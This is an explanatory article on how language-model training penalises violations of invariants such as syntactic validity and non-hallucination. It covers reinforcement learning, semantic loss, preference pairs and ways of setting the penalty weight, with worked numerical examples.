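# Training penalties for broken safety constraints: syntactic validity, non-hallucination and other invariants

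## What is a safety invariant, and why penalise its violation during training?

In work on language models, a safety invariant is a property that every output of a model should have, before and after any training. For example, if someone asks for a Python function, the output must parse as valid Python, and if someone asks for a person's birthday, the answer must not contain invented facts. One way to enforce an invariant is to subtract a penalty from an output's score whenever the output violates it during training, which makes similar outputs less likely.

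*SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for models that repeatedly revise their own answers. It gives "syntactic correctness" and "non-hallucination" as examples of safety-critical invariants. The penalties were passages in the next prompt that listed the broken rules, and the model's weights did not change. Calling a missing bracket a safety violation stretches the term, but the same method applies to more serious rules.

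### Checkers and violation costs

A checker is the program or model that tests whether an output satisfies an invariant. It assigns the output a number called the violation cost, usually 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

The checker for the Python function is a parser, which *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes as either accepting or rejecting a string. It is fast, takes almost no compute and requires no judgement. But it checks only syntax, so a function that parses may still return the wrong result or delete the user's files.

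No such program exists for invented facts. A person or model has to pick out the claims in an answer and check each one against sources that may be incomplete. The checker is often another language model that compares the answer with a reference. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, warn that such graders occasionally mark a wrong but confident answer as correct. On the related problem of detecting harmful content, *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports a learned checker that agrees with human judgments about 92% of the time, so roughly one output in twelve would get the wrong cost.

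The two rules also differ in why models break them. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's initial training on text leaves unavoidable errors on facts that the text doesn't repeat, but creates no such pressure towards errors on recurring patterns such as grammar. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will invent answers to at least 20% of birthday questions. So a penalty for bad syntax reinforces a pattern that the model can learn completely, while a penalty for invention can only change what the model does when it lacks a fact such as a birthday.

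### Every output, or the average output

An invariant in the strict sense is a per-output constraint: no single output may violate it. Writing $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the output and $c(x,y)$ for the violation cost, the requirement is $c(x,y)=0$ for every prompt and every output that the model can produce. Most training methods aim at something weaker, an expectation constraint, which limits the average:

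$$\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

If a violation counts as 1 and any other output as 0, the limit $d$ is the highest violation rate allowed. At $d = 0.02$, the model may return two unparseable functions in every hundred.

Limiting only the average is a practical choice. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) calls the strict problem hard to solve with neural networks, because the cost of every possible response would have to stay within the limit. A language model ordinarily gives some probability to any string of text, including bad ones, so training can reduce the violation rate but has no natural way to make it exactly zero.

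A model can also meet a limit on average cost while giving unsafe responses. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, work with costs that may be negative, where anything at or below 0 counts as safe. If a model answers two prompts at costs of −10 and 5, the average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of 0, yet the second answer is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation", and they reproduced it in training. They started from a model whose average cost was already under the limit although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the expectation constraint made it no safer, while training that penalised each unsafe response made such responses less frequent. When costs are only 0 or 1, no negative cost can offset a violation, but a milder version of the problem remains whenever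 $d$ is above zero. A model can produce output that always parses on common requests, fail on most of the rare ones, and still meet the limit.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that its weights determine. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights further after the initial training on a large body of text. In this setting, researchers call the model a policy and write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives output $y$ to prompt $x$. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss.

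In supervised fine-tuning the loss is low when the model gives high probability to a reference answer that somebody has supplied. The model's own mistakes never come up for scoring, so a penalty has nothing to attach to. Reinforcement learning works differently. The model writes its own outputs, a reward scores each one, and the loss is the average reward with its sign reversed. The basic update is the policy gradient:

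$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, and the advantage $A$ measures how much better an output scored than some baseline. Training samples some outputs, then shifts the weights to make those with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. This requires differentiating the model's probabilities but not the reward, so training can use a parser even though its yes-or-no output provides no gradient.

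Left to itself, this procedure can carry the model a long way from where it began. Most recipes therefore add a KL anchor, a term that penalises the trained model for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the one it started from:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of the logarithm of $\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. With $\beta = 0.04$, an output that has become ten times as likely since training began adds $0.04 \times \ln 10$, or about 0.09, to the penalty, compared with a typical reward of 1 for a correct answer. Peng and colleagues say the term limits drift and guards against over-optimising a reward model that may be inaccurate.

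The anchor pulls the model towards the starting model's behaviour, whether or not that behaviour satisfies the invariant. It helps to preserve valid syntax if the starting model wrote valid syntax, but it also helps to preserve that model's habit of inventing birthdays. Some recipes omit the anchor. For example, *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) leaves it out to encourage exploration.

The remaining piece is the baseline in the advantage. An older method, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares them with one another. The group-normalised advantage of output $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

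$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

*DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers, but four are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the model answers the birthday question four times and gets it right once. If the reward is 1 for the correct date and 0 for anything else, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

| Output | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
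|---|---|---|---|
| Correct date | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Wrong date | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Another wrong date | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

*OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on a convention. Dividing the sum of the squared deviations by three instead of four before taking the root gives advantages of 1.5 and −0.5. If all four answers had been wrong, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) concludes that a group with uniform scores contributes nothing to the update, however many of its answers were wrong.

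### Why task reward alone does not protect an invariant

In the table, the honest "I don't know" and the two invented dates receive the same push downwards. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes the standard reward for short factual questions as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or an expression of uncertainty. A guess with probability $p$ of being right therefore has an expected reward of $p$, so even a guess with one chance in 365 does better on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues show more generally that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade this way and give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who tune for headline scores face the same incentive outside the training run.

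Experiments in *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) support this argument, with one qualification. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, using GRPO with a reward for correctness alone. On CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, the untrained model without access to documents answered 40.1% correctly and 44.5% wrongly, and abstained on the other 15.4%. After training, it answered 42.8% correctly and 57.2% wrongly, and never abstained. The gain in accuracy was less than a fifth of the drop in abstentions, and the rest of the drop became errors. When the model could read retrieved documents, errors fell slightly, from 43.5% to 39.5%, because accuracy rose by more than eleven points, though abstentions again almost disappeared. Rewarding only correctness can thus reduce invention when the model is able to find the answer, but it removes the abstentions that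 would prevent invention when the model can't. To address this, Wei and colleagues score a wrong answer below an abstention.

Rewarding code for passing unit tests leaves a different gap, because ordinary tests compare a function's results with the expected ones and don't check how the function produced them. Suppose the developer forbids certain imports, such as a module that can run system commands. If four samples all pass the tests, each gets a reward of 1 and an advantage of zero, even if one of them uses the banned module. Subtracting a penalty of 1 for the violation reduces that sample's reward to 0 and its advantage to −1.73, while the advantages of the other three rise to +0.58 each.

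Syntax falls between these cases. A function that does not parse cannot pass any test, so the test reward already covers parsing. But a function with a missing bracket gets the same reward of 0 as one with a subtle logical error. When every sample fails on a hard problem, the model gets no signal to prefer the samples that parse. A separate penalty for syntax errors provides that signal.

The penalty is also not enough on its own. An empty function is syntactically valid, and Kalai and colleagues observe that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. The objective still has to include the task reward so that training does not favour such outputs.

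### Penalties compared with other ways of enforcing a rule

Developers can also enforce an invariant without changing the weights, by restricting decoding, filtering outputs or halting a run. Constrained decoding blocks, at each step of generation, any token after which no valid output is possible. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, note that fine-tuning does not guarantee strict conformance to a grammar, whereas blocking tokens does. However, blocking tokens skews the choice among valid outputs. In their example a grammar accepts 17 binary strings, 00000 and the sixteen five-digit strings that begin with 1, and the model gives all strings equal probability. Each valid string should come up one time in 17, yet 00000 comes up half the time, because half of all outputs start with 0 and only zeros may follow. The method also needs a checker that can judge half-finished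 text, which a parser can do and a fact-checker generally cannot, and *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) adds that its guarantee does not cover whether the program is correct. Filtering discards invalid outputs after the model has written them. It works with any checker of finished outputs, but each rejection requires another attempt, and the model may reach the limit on attempts before it produces a valid output. Halting limits the damage without producing a better output, as in Sahoo and colleagues' rule of ending a run once a cycle preserves none of its constraints. A training penalty changes what the model tends to write, so it needs no checker after training, but it reduces violations without guaranteeing that none occur. Developers can combine these methods. For example, *GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model on outputs that it generates under a grammar restriction,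 so that the weights adapt to the restriction.

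## How does a rule become a term in the training objective?

Training changes a model's weights by following a gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. A yes-or-no checker has no useful gradient. If a tiny change in the weights leaves the text the same, the penalty stays the same, and if it alters a token, the penalty may jump from 0 to 1. To get a usable gradient, developers score outputs sampled from the model, replace the check with a smooth function of the model's probabilities, or train on examples of what to write and what to avoid.

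### Scoring sampled outputs

The cost of one output jumps, but the average cost over many outputs changes smoothly. If a model returns unparseable functions 10% of the time, its average cost is 0.1, and a small change in the weights might bring that to 0.099. The average is a sum over every output $y$ that the model could give to prompt $x$:

$$\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, c(x,y)$$

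The weights $\theta$ appear only in the probabilities. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}\left[c(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

This is the policy gradient with the cost in place of the advantage. The cost enters only as a multiplier, so it can be discontinuous. Training estimates the gradient from a few sampled outputs and steps in the opposite direction, which makes high-cost outputs less likely.

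In practice, developers train the model to maximize $r - \lambda c$, where $r$ is the task reward, $c$ measures the violation, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much a violation counts. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a function that passes its tests but imports a banned module scores 0.5, compared with 1 for a clean pass and 0 for a clean failure. The gradient is estimated from sampled outputs, so it is noisy, and an output that the model never samples contributes nothing to it.

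### Semantic loss

The alternative to sampling is to work on the probabilities directly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, defined the semantic loss of a rule as minus the logarithm of the probability that the rule holds:

$$L_{\text{semantic}} = -\log P_\theta(\text{rule holds})$$

Suppose a form has three boxes and a valid answer ticks exactly one. A network ticks the boxes independently, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Three combinations satisfy the rule:

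| Ticked box | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 | 0.504 |
| Second only | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.054 |
| Third only | 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.024 |
| Any one of these | | 0.582 |

The rule holds with probability 0.582, so the loss is −ln 0.582, or 0.54. The calculation uses only multiplication, addition and a logarithm, so the loss has a gradient. Gradient descent here raises the first probability and lowers the other two. If they move to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.05, the rule holds with probability 0.712 and the loss falls to 0.34.

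The loss does not depend on which box is right. It would also be zero if the network ticked only the second box with certainty, and here it pushes up whichever box the network already gives the highest probability. Xu and colleagues therefore add it, multiplied by a weight, to an existing loss. The rule needs no reference answers, so they could apply it to unlabelled data. With only 100 labelled images of handwritten digits, a network's accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4% when they added the rule that every image belongs to exactly one class.

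Semantic loss scores probabilities instead of finished outputs, so developers can also add it to supervised fine-tuning. How much information it adds depends on how much the rule excludes. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) measures this by the share of true-or-false combinations that satisfy the rule. The rule "exactly one of three" allows three of eight combinations and provides 1.4 bits of information, while a rule that names the correct one allows only one combination and provides 3 bits. The paper shows that this quantity appears in the gradient of the loss, and that ordinary training on a reference text is a special case of semantic loss in which the rule is that every token of the text is a valid continuation. This suggests that a rule as loose as "the output parses" gives a weaker signal than a reference answer does.

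### Why the exact sum fails for long texts

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can write about $10^{94}$ different texts of 20 tokens. An exact calculation can still be feasible with that many terms if a network predicts each part of its output independently, as with the boxes. Software can then often compile the rule into a compact circuit of additions and multiplications that computes shared parts only once. This method doesn't carry over to a language model, because the probability of each token depends on all the tokens before it. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023) point out in *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* that even the probability of finding one particular token at one particular position is #P-hard to compute for such a model. Problems in this class involve counting solutions, and no efficient general method for them is known.

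In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) calculated the exact probability that DistilGPT2, a very small model, would complete a prompt with a word from a list of mostly swear words. They limited the completion to two tokens, and the calculation still took about 50,000 evaluations of the model. With a third token, the same method would take about 2.5 billion.

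Ahmed and colleagues approximate the sum in the neighbourhood of one output:

1. The model samples an output.
2. At each position, the method tries every possible token while holding the rest of the output fixed, and evaluates the model on each variant.
3. These evaluations give the probability of each token at that position, given all the others.
4. The method treats the positions as independent, with those probabilities, and computes the chance that the rule holds using a circuit.

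A Sudoku grid has 81 cells and nine digits, so step 2 produces 729 variants. It would produce five million for a text of 100 tokens with a vocabulary of 50,000. The approximation also provides little information about violations that are very different from the sampled output.

Ahmed and colleagues report modest gains from the penalty. A small recurrent network that filled in Sudoku grids one cell at a time produced valid solutions to 22.4% of test puzzles without the penalty and 28.2% with it. When the task was to find paths across a map, the penalty raised the share of valid paths from 76.6% to 79.0%.

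The exact sum is easy to compute again when a rule covers only a few statements. *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) applies semantic loss to facts where one implies another, as "a robin is a bird" implies "a robin is an animal". It reports that this fine-tuning made the model both more factual and more consistent. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse, because about 90% of the facts in the data were false and the model learned to label almost any statement false. The method requires someone to write down the facts and implications beforehand, which nobody can do for everything a chatbot might say.

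### When ordinary training already contains the penalty

The sum is also easy if the checker can judge one token at a time, since it then runs over a single vocabulary. Kim (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Training*, shows that standard supervised training already includes this penalty. Suppose the next token can be x, y or z, the program's scoping rules forbid z, and the reference text continues with x. If the model gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the standard loss splits in two:

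$$\underbrace{-\ln 0.3}_{1.204} = \underbrace{-\ln 0.6}_{0.511} + \underbrace{-\ln 0.5}_{0.693}$$

The 0.511 is the semantic loss of the rule "the next token is allowed", because the allowed tokens' total probability is 0.6. The remaining 0.693 is the loss for choosing badly between x and y once z is excluded. An extra penalty on disallowed tokens would therefore only increase the weight of a term already in the loss.

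Kim argues for removing the term if constrained decoding will block invalid tokens anyway, so that the model can use its capacity to choose among valid ones. In a test on an artificial language with 61 variable names, 12 of them in scope at a time, a model trained without the term came within 0.0004 of the lowest possible loss using an internal layer 11 units wide. With the term, the gap was still 0.05 at a width of 64. Blocking out-of-scope names reduced the disadvantage of the model trained with the term but did not eliminate it. The experiment was small and synthetic. Training without the term also does not penalize a model for putting half its probability on a forbidden token, so the model needs the blocking whenever it is used.

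The overlap with ordinary training may also explain some weak results for semantic loss. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) tested it on rules that language models had translated into logical formulas. Where the formulas were correct, the average change in F1, an accuracy score between 0 and 1, was at most 0.02, although F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.15 on Sudoku, one of the most tightly constrained tasks. The paper suggests that the ordinary loss had probably already taught the networks to avoid invalid combinations.

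### Negative examples and preference pairs

Developers can also show the model what to avoid. Unlikelihood training, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced to stop models repeating themselves, adds a loss for each unwanted token $t$:

$$L_{\text{unlikelihood}} = -\log\left(1 - \pi_\theta(t \mid \text{preceding text})\right)$$

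The loss is 0.69 when the unwanted token has a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 when it has a probability of 0.01. Richardson and colleagues note that this is also a semantic loss, for a rule containing "not".

Welleck and colleagues first applied the loss to reference texts, penalising the model for assigning probability to words that had already appeared. But a model makes different mistakes when it continues its own writing, so they also had it generate continuations and penalised each token that belonged to a repeated phrase. As in reinforcement learning, the violations come from the model's own outputs, but here the gradient comes directly from the token's probability. Fewer than 1,500 updates reduced repetition substantially.

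The loss specifies what the model should avoid but not what it should write instead. Suppose a model that doesn't know a person's birthday gives "March" a probability of 0.5, "May" 0.3 and "unknown" 0.2. Under Welleck and colleagues' gradient formula, a penalty on "March" lowers its score (the number from which the model computes the probability) in proportion to 0.5, and raises the scores of "May" and "unknown" in proportion to 0.3 and 0.2. The score of "May", another invented month, therefore rises the most.

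A preference pair names the replacement. The checker looks at two outputs for the same prompt, and an output that satisfies the invariant, $y^+$, becomes the preferred partner of one that violates it, $y^-$. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method from 2023, then minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

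where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the reference model holds the trained one back. The checker only sorts the outputs, so its lack of a gradient doesn't matter.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two terms, so halving the probability of the valid output and quartering that of the invalid one lowers the loss exactly as much as doubling the first and leaving the second unchanged. When both probabilities fall, the lost probability goes to texts outside the pair, which may also violate the invariant. Zhao and colleagues add that such methods may not teach a model to avoid bad outputs that are missing or scarce in the data.

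### What to charge, and where

A developer also has to decide how to scale the penalty. A binary penalty is simple, but it treats one invented date and ten invented dates alike. If every sampled output violates the rule, the penalties are all equal and don't favor the least bad output. *Learning from Failures* (2026) criticizes right-or-wrong rewards in GRPO on similar grounds, because they push all failed outputs down equally, whatever went wrong in each.

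A graded cost, such as the number of unsupported claims, separates bad outputs from worse ones. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to produce such a cost for harmful content, using human judgments about which of two responses was more harmful. People also labeled each response as safe or unsafe, which set zero as the boundary between the two. Because scores can fall on either side of zero, very safe responses can offset unsafe ones in the average, an effect that Peng and colleagues found and called "safety compensation". Adding scores together can have the same effect within one output. *RAPO* (2026) adds a safety score of −1, 0 or 1 to a general score of −1 or 1, so an output with the worst safety score and a good general score gets the same total as one with the best safety score and a bad general score.

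The penalty must also be assigned to specific tokens. Dai and colleagues apply it at the last token because their cost model scores only complete responses. GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, so if a 200-token function lacks one bracket, training lowers the probability of all 200 tokens. The harmless tokens also appear in functions that parse, where training raises their probability, so the errors tend to cancel over many samples. Welleck and colleagues penalize the offending token directly, which avoids these errors but requires a checker that can locate the fault. This is simple for a repeated phrase or a banned import. It is harder for a missing bracket, which has no token of its own and which a parser may not detect until several lines later. A contradiction between two sentences has no single location either.

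A developer with several rules can combine them into one penalty or give each its own. Dai and colleagues combine 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to financial crime, and count a response as safe only if it is clear of all of them. This leaves one weight to set. But a combined violation rate of 5% could consist entirely of syntax errors or entirely of invented facts, and a drop in a common violation can hide a rise in a rare one. Separate penalties, as in $r - \lambda_1 c_1 - \lambda_2 c_2$, prevent this but require the developer to choose more weights.

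### Rare violations

In policy-gradient training, a model learns directly about a violation only when it commits one. Suppose one output in 1,000 violates the rule and the trainer samples eight outputs per prompt. The chance that a group contains at least one violation is $1 - 0.999^8$, or 0.8%. The other 99.2% of groups may still teach the model about the task, but their rewards contain no information about the rule. The table gives this probability for other violation rates. Its last column shows the average number of samples needed to see both a violation and a compliant output, using a formula from *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025).

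| Violation rate | Groups of eight with a violation | Samples needed to see both outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 10 |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0008% | 1,000,000 |

At a violation rate of one in 1,000, an update based on 128 prompts with eight outputs each would contain about one violation. If the other seven outputs in its group all earn full reward, the violating output gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. The update then discourages the violation based on a single example, along with anything else peculiar to that example. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that GRPO updates are noisy when successes are this rare, and the same reasoning applies to rare failures.

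One remedy is to keep sampling until enough groups contain both outcomes. *DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning system for language models, does this for right and wrong answers, replacing every group whose outputs are all correct or all incorrect. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such groups "silent". *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), however, argues that the filter tends to discard prompts on which the model nearly always succeeds, and these are the prompts where rare failures occur. With a combined reward, a group can also pass the filter without containing any violation, because differing task scores are enough.

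Zhao and colleagues instead trained a second model to seek out bad outputs, and lowered the main model's probability of writing them. In the two-token experiment, standard reinforcement learning cut the probability of a bad output quickly at first but then made little further progress. Their method kept reducing it to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward. The method also gave a better trade-off between average performance and the rate of bad outputs in models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters, though these are small models. Zhao and colleagues expect the search to be harder if the starting model already behaves well, because the second model then finds few bad outputs to learn from.

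Training can still reduce the probability of violations it never samples. The model may generalise from similar outputs, or other outputs may gain probability, which leaves less for the violations. Both effects are indirect, and a developer can't count on either for a particular violation.

### Why the violation rate does not reach zero

A language model computes a score $a_i$ for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax:

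$$p_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

The exponential of any finite number is positive, so every token keeps some probability. Training can push a forbidden token's score very low, but only a score of minus infinity would give a probability of exactly zero.

The penalty's gradient also shrinks as the forbidden output becomes less likely. In unlikelihood training, the gradient on the forbidden token's score is proportional to the token's probability, so it is 500 times smaller at a probability of 0.001 than at 0.5. In a simplified model with one adjustable score and a fixed learning rate, cutting the probability from 1% to 0.1% takes about ten times as many steps as cutting it from 10% to 1%.

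Small probabilities add up over long outputs. If each token has a one-in-100,000 chance of breaking the grammar, about 1% of 1,000-token programs will contain an error.

To make the probability of breaking a rule exactly zero, a developer has to intervene in decoding. Ahmed and colleagues compared a penalty with a ban as ways to make GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, less toxic. The penalty lowered the probability of words on a list of slurs and profanities, while the ban set it to zero during generation. They started from a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on its own non-toxic outputs, and counted the prompts for which an automated scorer rated at least one of 25 continuations toxic.

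| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 14.1% |
| With the ban | 10.7% |
| With the penalty | 9.8% |
| With both | 9.2% |

The ban eliminated the listed words, but the model could still write toxic sentences without them. Although the penalty didn't guarantee that any particular word would be absent, it did slightly better overall, perhaps because training also made the model less likely to write the kinds of sentence in which those words appear.

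## How is the weight of the penalty set?

Training on $r - \lambda c$ requires a value for the penalty weight $\lambda$. If it is too small, the model earns more by breaking the rule than by keeping it. If it is too large, the model gives up task reward to avoid violations that the developer would have tolerated. Developers often find it easier to name an acceptable violation rate than a weight, so they state the rate and let training find the weight:

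$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le d$$

Reinforcement learning researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) sets out the general form, in which an agent takes a series of actions and the limit applies to their total cost. A language model that gets one score for a finished response is a simple case.

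A small example shows how the methods differ. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. Response A earns a reward of 1 but always breaks the rule, like a function that passes every test by using a banned module. Response B earns 0.6 without breaking it. The developer allows A at most 10% of the time. If the model gives A with probability $p$, its expected reward is $0.6 + 0.4p$ and it breaks the rule with probability $p$. The best permitted choice is therefore $p = 0.1$, with an expected reward of 0.64.

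### A fixed weight

With a fixed weight, the objective is $0.6 + (0.4 - \lambda)p$. This is linear in $p$, so its maximum is at $p = 0$ or $p = 1$ unless $\lambda = 0.4$. At $\lambda = 0.3$, A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.6, so the model learns to always give A. At $\lambda = 0.5$, A scores only 0.5, so the model learns to always give B. At $\lambda = 0.4$, every mixture scores the same, so no fixed weight makes giving A 10% of the time the single best policy.

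The jump is less abrupt over many prompts, because the gain from breaking the rule varies. With a fixed weight $\lambda$, the model breaks the rule wherever the gain exceeds $\lambda$. If the gains were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a weight of 0.9 would produce an average violation rate of 10%, with all the violations on the tenth of prompts where the gain is largest. But to choose the weight for a 10% rate in advance, the developer would need to know how the gains are distributed, and the distribution shifts as the model learns.

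### A Lagrange multiplier

A Lagrange multiplier is a weight that training adjusts. The objective becomes

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\, \max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}[c] - d\right)$$

and after each update of the model, the trainer moves the weight by a step of size $\eta$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\mathbb{E}[c] - d)\right)$$

The weight rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization* notes that this problem has the same optimal value as the original one if some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit (a Slater-type condition). Always giving B does so here. For a given $\lambda$, the highest value the model can reach is the larger of $1 - 0.9\lambda$ (always A) and $0.6 + 0.1\lambda$ (always B). This maximum is smallest at $\lambda = 0.4$, where both equal 0.64.

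The value 0.4 is the rate at which the best achievable reward rises as the limit is relaxed. Relaxing the limit from 10% to 11% would raise that reward by 0.4 × 0.01, or 0.004.

But finding the right weight doesn't produce the right model. Suppose the model adapts fully after each change in the weight, and $\eta$ is 0.1. At $\lambda = 0.395$ the model always gives A, which exceeds the limit by 0.9, so the weight rises to 0.485. The model then always gives B, and the weight falls by 0.01 a step. After nine steps it is back at 0.395 and the cycle repeats. The model gives A in one step out of ten, so the average over training is 10%, but no version of the model gives A 10% of the time. A developer who stops training at the wrong step gets a model that always breaks the rule.

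*Certifiable Safe RLHF* criticizes multiplier methods because their guarantees apply to an average over the policies that training passes through, and averaging the weights of a large model is not a workable substitute. Real models change gradually, so they pass through intermediate mixtures, but the lag between the model and the multiplier can still make both overshoot.

### The update in Safe RLHF

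Dai and colleagues brought the multiplier to language models in 2023 with their method Safe RLHF. It limits the average cost, and its update works on the logarithm of the weight:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, \hat{J}_C$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size and $\hat{J}_C$ is a moving average of how far the cost exceeds the limit. The logarithm keeps the weight positive. The extra factor $\lambda_k$ appears because the update follows the gradient with respect to $\ln \lambda$, and it makes larger weights change faster. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the value in the first round of training, an excess of 2 raises a weight of 10 to 12.2, but a weight of 0.1 only to 0.1002. A weight that has dropped close to zero therefore rises slowly when violations return.

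The model update weights reward by $1/(1+\lambda)$ and cost by $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, so a large multiplier $\lambda$ shifts weight from reward to cost without making the step larger. In later rounds, Dai and colleagues lowered the limit on average cost from 0, the boundary between safe and harmful, to −3, which left a margin.

They also compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, using GPT-4 to judge the responses. Weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5 or more did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the multiplier. This is evidence that an adjustable weight avoids the need to search for a good fixed one, though a fixed weight they didn't test, such as one between 2 and 5, might match it.

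### A rectified penalty

A rectified penalty charges only for the part of the average cost that exceeds the limit:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[r] - \lambda \max\left(0,\; \mathbb{E}[c] - d\right)$$

In the example, the objective rises with $p$ up to 10%, because violations below the limit carry no penalty. Beyond 10% its slope is $0.4 - \lambda$, so it falls if $\lambda$ is above 0.4. The table compares the two kinds of penalty at a weight of 0.5.

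| Share of A | Expected reward | With an ordinary penalty | With a rectified penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The ordinary penalty is best at 0% and the rectified one at 10%. Any weight above 0.4 gives the same optimum, so the developer only has to choose one that is large enough. At a weight of 0.3, the model would still always give A.

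*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain this. It treats constrained training as a game in which an opponent chooses the multiplier from a bounded set, and shows that the game is equivalent to the constrained problem if the set contains an optimal multiplier and Slater's condition holds. If the opponent can choose any value from 0 to $\lambda$, the most damaging choice is $\lambda$ when the model is over the limit and 0 when it is under, which gives the rectified penalty. In practice, $\lambda$ has to be larger than the optimal multiplier. With $\lambda$ at exactly 0.4, every share of A from 10% to 100% scores 0.64, so the penalty doesn't keep the model at 10%. The paper's language-model experiment used a 70-million-parameter model and tracked whether the objective converged, so it provides little evidence about violation rates.

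The size of the weight still matters during training. With $\lambda = 20$, the slope is +0.4 below the limit and −19.6 above it, so the push down is 49 times as strong as the push up. The model moves back and forth around the limit and may spend much of its time well below it.

Noise adds to this, because the trainer estimates the average cost from a batch. Suppose the penalty switches on when more than 10% of a batch of 32 outputs violate the rule. If the model's true violation rate is 8%, the penalty would still switch on in about a quarter of batches. If the true rate is 12%, it would stay off in about 45% of them. A larger batch reduces both errors.

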